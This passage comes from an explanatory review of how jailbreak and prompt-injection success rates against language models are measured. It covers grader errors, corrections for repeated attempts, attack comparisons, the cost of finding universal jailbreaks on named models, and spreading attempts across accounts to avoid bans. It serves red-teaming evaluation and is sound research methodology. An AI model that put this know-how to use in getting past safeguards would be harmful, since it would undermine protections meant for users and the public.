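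The audit also found that grader errors inflated the ASR of some attacks much more than others. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's ASR by the grader's precision on that attack. In the audit's featured comparison, the method of Hughes and colleagues, which randomly varies the request, had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after.

### Does repeated sampling make the problem worse?

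An earlier audit by an overlapping group was more reassuring. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had two people check 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. When the model gave one response per request, with no randomness in its choice of words, 59% of the flagged responses were harmful. When it gave many responses and the grader flagged only one, 54% were. The researchers chose these lone flags because they expected them to be the least reliable.

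They then corrected the success rates of five attacks on four models. For single responses, they multiplied the attack success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of its flags that were correct. For 50 responses per request, they estimated the chance that at least one flag was correct. The table shows results for four of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | One response: reported | One response: corrected | 50 responses: reported | 50 responses: corrected |
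|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 71% | 57% | 96% | 95% |
| GCG | 32% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| BEAST | 21% | 17% | 52% | 50% |
| PAIR | 12% | 9% | 36% | 34% |

The correction lowered the 50-response rates much less. Beyer and colleagues say this is because most broken requests had several harmful responses among the 50, so a request still counted as broken if some of its flags were false.

The sizes of these corrections are doubtful. The stated precision of 59% would have reduced GCG's 32% to 19%, but the single-response figures imply a precision of about 79%. One corrected rate elsewhere in the results is higher than the original, although removing false positives can't raise a rate. The reviewers also didn't check runs with several flags as a separate group, so the claim that these runs contained several real successes depends on the grader's labels and the assumed precision.

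The two audits may have reached different conclusions because their attacks and budgets differed. The grader doesn't explain it, since both used HarmBench requests and chose responses with StrongREJECT at about the same threshold. Beyer and colleagues mostly used prompts that an algorithm had optimized or another model had rewritten, and made 50 attempts with each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* features an attack that changes characters at random, and describes running it for up to 10,000 attempts. It reports that one flag from this attack was weak evidence of a real success. False flags are also far more likely in 10,000 attempts than in 50.

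The corrected ASR also depends on the correction method. Suppose a grader counts 80% of requests as broken, each with five flags, and its precision is 30%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a corrected ASR of 24%, but this ignores how many flags each request had. Estimating the chance that each request has at least one real flag gives 67% if the errors are independent. Part of the large drop for random variations may therefore come from the multiplication.

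Differences in attack type and number of attempts could plausibly explain why the audits disagree, but neither audit varied the number of attempts while holding the attack fixed. The reassuring result applies to a few dozen attempts with fairly effective prompts and shouldn't be extended to thousands of attempts with weak ones.

### Reviewing every flag

The inflation found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't apply directly to the published results of Hughes and colleagues, because they reviewed every flagged response by hand. They counted a response as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if the information was incomplete.

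They also noticed that the grader's false positives followed patterns, and they added filters to stop these from ending a run too early:

| Recurring false positive | Filter |
|---|---|
| The response repeats or rewords the request | It must differ from the request by more than eight words |
| The response is too short to be useful | It must be over 50 words long |
| The response is in another language | The length rule removes most of these, because they are usually short |
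| The model tries to decode the altered text instead of answering | Exclude responses with certain telltale phrases |

Filters like these lower f but can also remove real successes, such as a short answer that gives the one fact an attacker needs.

Because each run stopped at its first flag, the researchers had at most 159 responses to review for each model. If a reviewer rejected the flag, they counted the request as a failure and didn't resume the run, which is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off. The published rates can therefore miss some successes, but they would include a false one only if a reviewer made a mistake.

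The tester can avoid this problem by continuing after each rejected flag, reviewing flags in order until a reviewer confirms a success or the budget runs out. In the previous section's invented test set (a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 4), a run of up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests would require about 530 reviews if f is 0.1%, and about 170 if f is 0.01%. One person could do these reviews in a few days, and the resulting success rate needs no statistical correction for false positives.

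One attack on a heavily defended version of Llama 3 produced only 65 flags, so Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) labelled them all in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. This full review lowered the ASR from 36.7% (22 of 60 requests) to 11.7% (seven of 60). The flagged requests averaged about three flags each, but about two-thirds of these requests had no real success.

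### Correcting the rate from a sample of flags

When there are too many flags to review, the tester can label a random sample and estimate precision, p. Gao recommends the simplest correction, which is to multiply ASR by p. In Gao's audit, this would lower the HarmBench classifier's success rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-3B, it would lower the rate from 3% to 2.7%, further from the true rate, because the correction removes false positives but doesn't add back missed successes.

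Gao's data has one response per item. With many attempts, a request can have several flags, and only one needs to be real. If each flag is real with probability p, independently of the others, a request with m flags is broken with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Flags on the request (m) | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 98% |
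| 10 | 65% | 97% | nearly 100% |

If the grader's precision is 30%, a request with five flags has an 83% chance of being broken, compared with 30% for a request with one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flags per request instead of stopping at the first. Limbach and colleagues correct ASR by averaging this probability over all requests, counting unflagged requests as zero.

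The formula fails when the flags on a request share the same error. Suppose 20 requests have five flags each, and 30% of all the flags are real. If real and false flags are mixed at random, about 17 requests are broken, as the formula predicts. If instead every flag is real on six of the requests and false on the other 14, only six are broken, which is the result of multiplying the 20 flagged requests by the precision. Real data usually lies between these two cases.

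OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the graders that Wan and colleagues tested, shows how shared errors can arise. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher judged harmless, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. The tool looks only at the response, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can trigger it. If a model refuses such a request in similar words every time, 100 flags are hardly better evidence of a successful jailbreak than one.

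Large budgets make this worse. If f is 0.1%, an unbreakable request gets about ten false flags in 10,000 attempts. If the average precision across the test set is 30%, the formula gives that request a 97% chance of being broken, even though the precision for that request is zero.

Easy requests can also distort the average. Suppose one request has 900 flags, all real, and nine others have one false flag each. The precision across all flags is 99%, so either method would count nearly all ten requests as broken, although only one is. A safer way to use multiplication is to review one randomly chosen flag from each flagged request. A request with a real flag is broken, so the share of all requests with a confirmed flag can't exceed the true ASR. This holds no matter how the errors are related, as long as the reviewers are right.

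Limbach and colleagues point out that even if the estimate of p is unbiased, chance variation in it makes the corrected ASR too low on average, because the formula is concave in p. If the true precision is 30% and a request has five flags, estimating p from ten labels gives an average corrected ASR of 76% instead of 83%. With 100 labels, the shortfall is less than one percentage point. They add that the corrected rate is still not a guaranteed lower bound, because precision may differ between requests and errors may be correlated.

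### Why error rates for single responses don't correct ASR@N

If a tester knows f and t, there is a standard correction for the success rate of single responses:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-step attacks, applies the correction to a measured success rate of 70.6%, with f at 12% and t at 85%. On these figures the corrected rate is (0.706 − 0.12) / (0.85 − 0.12), or 80%, so the grader understated success by almost ten points. The paper gives the result as about 70%, which would mean that the grader's errors almost cancelled.

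The same correction doesn't work on ASR@N, because f is the error rate for one response, while ASR@N counts requests. In the invented test set, with f = 0.1% and t = 1, the true ASR@1,000 was 67.5% and the measured rate was 88.1%. Correcting with f changes the measured rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. The relevant error rate is the chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 attempts, which is 63.2%. Using that instead of f gives a corrected ASR@1,000 of about 68%.

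This version is very sensitive to f. If the tester estimated f as 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the corrected ASR would be 80%. At 10,000 attempts, the measured ASR would be almost 100% whatever the true rate was, so the correction could not recover the true rate.

It also assumes that f is the same for every request and that the grader never misses a success. If t is below 1, the chance of missing a broken request depends on that request's θ, so no single error rate applies to all requests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking a grader again when its labels are used to score whole requests, even if it has passed a check on individual responses.

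### Auditing a large run

To correct a whole curve, the tester needs labels from across the run:

1. Keep sampling after a flag, up to the full budget, and record the attempt number of every flag.
2. Choose flags at random for review, with at least one from every flagged request and some from each range of attempts, such as 1–100, 101–1,000 and 1,001–10,000. Don't tell the reviewers which attack, model or attempt a response came from.
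3. Review a random sample of unflagged responses too.
4. Estimate precision separately for each request and range of attempts, combining similar requests where there are too few flags. Weight the labels to allow for groups that the sample over-represents.
5. Recalculate ASR at each budget. Count a request as broken from its first confirmed success, discard the flags that reviewers rejected, and use 1 − (1 − p)^m for requests with only unreviewed flags.
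6. Redraw whole requests, each with all its flags and labels, and repeat steps 4 and 5 to get an interval.

Limbach and colleagues chose which flags to label in a similar way. They reviewed 100 flags for each attack, or all of them if there were fewer. They took more flags from requests that had more, and at least one from every flagged request.

Most of the labels should go to requests with few flags. One confirmed success is enough for an easy request, even if it has hundreds of flags. Reviewers may need to check every flag on a hard request, but there are usually only a handful. If they check them all, the tester can count the successes the grader caught and use that count in the unbiased formula or to fit a beta-binomial model. A forecast from those counts would predict real successes instead of flags.

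For one request with independent attempts, the grader's precision should be the same early and late in the run, so comparing labels from different attempt ranges can reveal a change in the model or grader. Across the whole test set, the precision of first flags falls even if neither changes, so the tester shouldn't apply a precision measured on the first 100 attempts to the rest of the run.

The tester also needs a separate estimate of the grader's error rates for each attack and model. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the grader makes different errors on two attacks, the less successful one can appear better. Wan and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared models. The attack's success rate was 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The rates based on human labels differed little,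 at 4.2% and 5.0%.

### Panels of graders

Some testers use several graders and count a response as a success only if most or all of them flag it. This works well if the graders make independent mistakes. Three graders that each have a false positive rate f of 1% would then all flag only one in a million unsuccessful responses. But if the other two also flag one in ten of a grader's false positives, a panel that requires all three to agree has an f of 0.1%, and it would falsely flag about ten of 10,000 attempts at an unbreakable request.

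*A Coin Flip for Safety* found strong signs of shared errors. On some requests, its four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. On responses that all the other graders had misjudged, one grader's accuracy was 17%, compared with 54% overall, and another's was 30%, compared with 59%. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every correct grader look wrong, but the 95% agreement in the label check suggests that such mistakes were uncommon. Averaging the graders' scores didn't bring them clearly into line with human ratings.

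Requiring agreement also discards real successes. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, the eight graders unanimously flagged only ten of the 1,040 responses, so requiring unanimity would have caught at most nine of the 48 real successes. Accepting a flag from any one grader would have counted 122 responses as successes, at least 74 of them wrongly.

Another option is to drop requests that graders handle badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a subset of 41 requests on which average grader accuracy was 70%, compared with 57% for all 100. The researchers chose the subset using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes what ASR measures, especially at large budgets if those 59 include many of the hardest requests to jailbreak.

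A panel of graders is more useful for deciding which responses people should review. The eight graders in the audit by Wan and colleagues disagreed on 112 responses, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes. Reviewing only those would have taken about a tenth of the work of labelling every response. The tester would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because errors that all the graders share don't produce disagreement.

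## Reporting and comparing results across budgets

The ranking of two attacks can change with the attempt budget. Feng and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using the HarmBench classifier as grader. At one attempt per request, random text variations succeeded less often than prompts written by ADV-LLM, a trained attack model, but by 15 attempts the random variations had the higher success rate.

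The curves can cross because the average θ determines ASR at one attempt, while the left tail of the θ distribution determines how fast ASR rises with more attempts. The table shows two invented attacks whose θ values follow beta distributions, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 for attack A and α = 0.4 and β = 4 for attack B.

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 46% | 41% |
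| 100 | 66% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 89% |

Attack B overtakes attack A after about 20 attempts. Nearly a quarter of requests have a θ below 0.1% under attack A, compared with about an eighth under attack B.

Grader errors may have contributed to the crossing that Feng and colleagues found. Wan and colleagues audited the same classifier and measured a false positive rate of 0.6%. At that rate, about 9% of unbreakable requests would look broken after 15 attempts. One attack may also produce more misleading responses than the other.

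Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 50 requests. They compared DeepInception, which puts each request inside a fictional story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds each) |
| Revised settings | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

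Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen, since the margins of error on the two gaps are roughly 19 and 17 points. But the design can't isolate the effect of the number of responses, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one. If all requests were equally hard, five independent searches with a 16% success rate each would break about 58% of them, close to the original 64%. Comparing one search of five rounds with five searches of one round would have separated the two effects, since both allow five responses. Even then, rewriting would have used more computing power because it makes extra model calls.

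### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

To define what is being measured, a tester has to state what counts as a success, which population of requests the test set represents, what access and resources the attacker has, and how attempts are combined, such as "at least one success in 100". Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing results with different definitions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. A larger sample would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

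A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B gave them unequal numbers of attempts. Generation Exploitation, which changes only the model's sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%, while GCG, which searches for text to add to the request, had 31%. But Generation Exploitation used the best of 392 responses to each request, and GCG used a single response to the final version of its prompt. If each attempt independently has a success probability θ of only 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. A fairer test would have counted a GCG success at any of 392 steps in its search.

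Even when budgets match, a high success rate isn't valid evidence that a model is unsafe if the requests aren't clearly harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy.

The grader can also make equally vulnerable models appear to differ. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes more false positives on the first model and misses more successes on the second.

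### A baseline with the same budget

An attack's success rate combines the effect of its wording with the effect of trying many times. To separate them, the tester can send the unmodified request the same number of times, with the same sampling settings and grader. The next table compares attack B from above with unmodified requests, for which θ follows a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 4.

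| Attempts per request | Attack | Unmodified request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| 10 | 41% | 23% | 17 points |
| 100 | 74% | 49% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 89% | 68% | 22 points |

(The differences are calculated before rounding.) Comparing 100 attempts using the attack with a single unmodified request would give the attack a 69-point advantage, of which only 25 points come from its wording. The curves also show that reaching 74% without the attack would take about 2,800 attempts instead of 100.

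An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods, at about 50 attempts each, with a baseline of one response per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best method scored 88%, and many scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues matched the baseline to the methods by sending that model the unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, and they got 83%. They used a different grader, and the 160 requests included harmless ones, so 83% is a poor measure of the model's safety. The result is still good evidence that repetition alone could account for much of the published success.

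MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, reports a "resilience gap", the fall in the share of safe responses when a model is under attack. It uses the same graders with and without the attack. The gap measures the effect of the attack's wording only if the number of attempts is also the same in both conditions.

Comparing attacks at the same number of attempts can be unfair, because one attack may spend an hour of computing on a single prompt while another sends thousands of variations that each take little compute. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping either the attack budget or the success rate the same across attacks. If both differ, the comparison is usually meaningful only when one attack is better on every measure.

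### How large a difference has to be

Many test sets are too small to reliably rank attacks with similar success rates. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. If one attack succeeded on 75 of 150 requests and another on 60, their success rates would differ by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the tester treated the results as independent.

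Comparing the attacks request by request can shrink that margin considerably. If the 60 requests that the second attack broke were all among the 75 that the first broke, the margin would fall to about five points. The margin shrinks most when the same requests are hard for both attacks. This comparison requires a published result for each request, since two overall percentages don't show how many requests both attacks broke.

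Implementation choices add variation that these intervals don't include. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of prompt template, text filtering and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. A 14-point gap between papers could therefore come from implementation choices alone.

### What a usable report contains

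A reader needs enough detail to know what the rate measures and to compare it with another:

1. **The attempt.** State what changes between attempts, whether the attacker sees earlier responses, and which sampling settings the model uses. Don't assume that temperature zero makes repeats identical.
2. **The whole curve.** Give ASR at one attempt, ten, 100 and so on. Mark the largest budget actually tested, and show forecasts beyond it in a different style, with the method and the number of attempts behind them. SABER's small average error, for example, applies to a tenfold extrapolation.
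3. **The stopping rule.** State whether runs ended at the first flag and whether they continued after a reviewer rejected it.
4. **The grader and its audit.** Give its version, instructions, temperature and threshold, along with its precision at small and large budgets. Show the curve before and after correction.
5. **The baseline.** Plot the unmodified requests at the same budgets.
6. **The uncertainty.** Identify the test set, and redraw whole requests with all their attempts to get an interval. Repeating the full run can reveal variation that one run misses.
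7. **The records.** Publish each request's results by attempt number, where this is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without detailed records, other researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison later.

The warning about temperature zero comes from *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), which tested two hosted Anthropic models at that setting by sending each one 20 harmless prompts, ten times per prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5%.

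### How consistently a jailbreak works

Monteuuis and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires all k attempts to succeed, which happens with probability θ^k. As k grows, the average of θ^k over the test set falls towards the share of requests that succeed every time. This measure therefore depends on the requests with the highest θ, while ASR@N at large budgets depends on those with the lowest. For attack B, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 41% of requests, but all ten succeed on only about 0.02%.

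Monteuuis and colleagues also used consistency to choose better prompts. Their search accepted a prompt only after the grader returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one. This raised the share of prompts that later passed another ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 percentage points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they describe an evaluation set of only ten prompts but calculate their confidence intervals as if there were 1,000. If ten is correct, the intervals are about ten times too narrow. They recommend that researchers report the thresholds used in both the search and the test, along with the grader's temperature.

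### What a reliable jailbreak costs

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of finding one jailbreak that works on many requests. They built 1,000 random combinations from 67 mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then the promising ones on 24 others, and used the full set only for those that passed both rounds.

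These are the results for the four main models in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. The expected cost is roughly

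price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

with an upward correction if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other. Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 5% of combinations pass the first test, and one in 50 is universal. Each combination then takes 8 + 0.05 × 95, or 12.75, attempts on average, and finding a universal jailbreak costs about $13 before the correction.

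The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed strategy. Without the eight-request test, the median cost across the five areas rose from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models didn't change, so it is more reliable than the prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every area, but the technical report requires success in only one area and lists no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

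The $14,000 figure is a statistical bound. Timm and colleagues calculated it with the rule of three, as if the search had found about three universal jailbreaks. The bound applies only to a search through similar combinations. It doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which might find a jailbreak for less.

The grader's misses matter more here than its false positives. In an audit of 600 responses, it wrongly marked 2.3% of failures as successes, far too few to make an ineffective jailbreak look universal. But it missed a third of the successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would on average be scored as succeeding on only 67% of them, below the 75% threshold. This may help explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. Ten expert-chosen combinations did pass the threshold on the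 older Grok 4.3, however, so it was possible to reach.

A model can have a high ASR@10,000 and no universal jailbreak if a different rare prompt works for each request. ASR@N and the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak are therefore separate measures, and neither can replace the other.

Other researchers measure effort in time or computation. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. These times depend on the testers' skill. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the success rate against the average computation used per request and reports how much is needed to reach 50%. It records this amount as infinite if an attack doesn't reach 50% within its budget, although a larger budget might have been enough.

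### Choosing the budget

For a single attacker, the relevant N is the number of attempts they can make before they run out of money or time, or lose access. If an attempt costs one cent, $100 buys 10,000 attempts on one request. At a limit of 60 attempts a minute, those attempts would take less than three hours.

Account bans can stop an attacker much sooner. Beyer and colleagues note that a provider could spot someone sending large numbers of very similar prompts. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ and independently leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of at least one success before losing the account is

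θ / (θ + b − θb)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (θ) and a 1% chance of getting the account banned (b), an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. With ten accounts, the chance would be about 61% if the provider didn't link them. A tester with special permission to make 10,000 attempts measures the model's resistance without the protection of bans, so the result can overstate what an ordinary user could do.

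Across many users, the success rate for one attempt matters more than ASR at a large budget, because the expected number of harmful responses is the number of attack attempts multiplied by their average θ. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, argues that even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful responses across millions of daily interactions. However, the calculation must exclude ordinary conversations. If ten million daily interactions include 1,000 attack attempts with an average θ of 0.2%, the model gives about two harmful responses a day.

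If one harmful answer could spread to everyone, all users' attempts count towards the same N. A request with a θ of one in 100,000 would probably fail for any one person, but if 100,000 people each tried it once, there would be a 63% chance of at least one success.

More attempts don't always help. In AI4I's tests of frontier models, successful attacks usually adapted to refusals and needed only one or two rounds of changes. For such attacks, a curve of success rate over the first few rounds may be more useful than a forecast for 10,000 attempts.

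### What laboratories publish

Anthropic reports success rates at several budgets in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. The examples here concern prompt injection, where an attempt is one try at hijacking an AI agent. Their success rates can't be compared directly with those for jailbreak requests.

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that single attempts against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A reader who saw only the single-attempt rate for the graphical interface would greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

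The percentages at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests the test had 14 scenarios or a multiple of 14. If it had only 14, the 95% interval around 57.1% would run from about 29% to 82%, and the safeguards' apparent benefit would be a difference of three scenarios.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarizes the Claude Fable 5 system card's result for adaptive prompt injection in coding as a 0.41% success rate with 200 attempts per scenario. The meaning of this rate depends on what it counts. If it is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model resisted the attacks in almost every scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, attacks succeeded an average of 0.82 times per scenario and could have broken as many as 82% of the scenarios.

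Rankings should also include the attempt budget, because models could rank differently at one attempt than at 100. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's result on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark as the lowest yet, but that might be true at one of these budgets and not the other.
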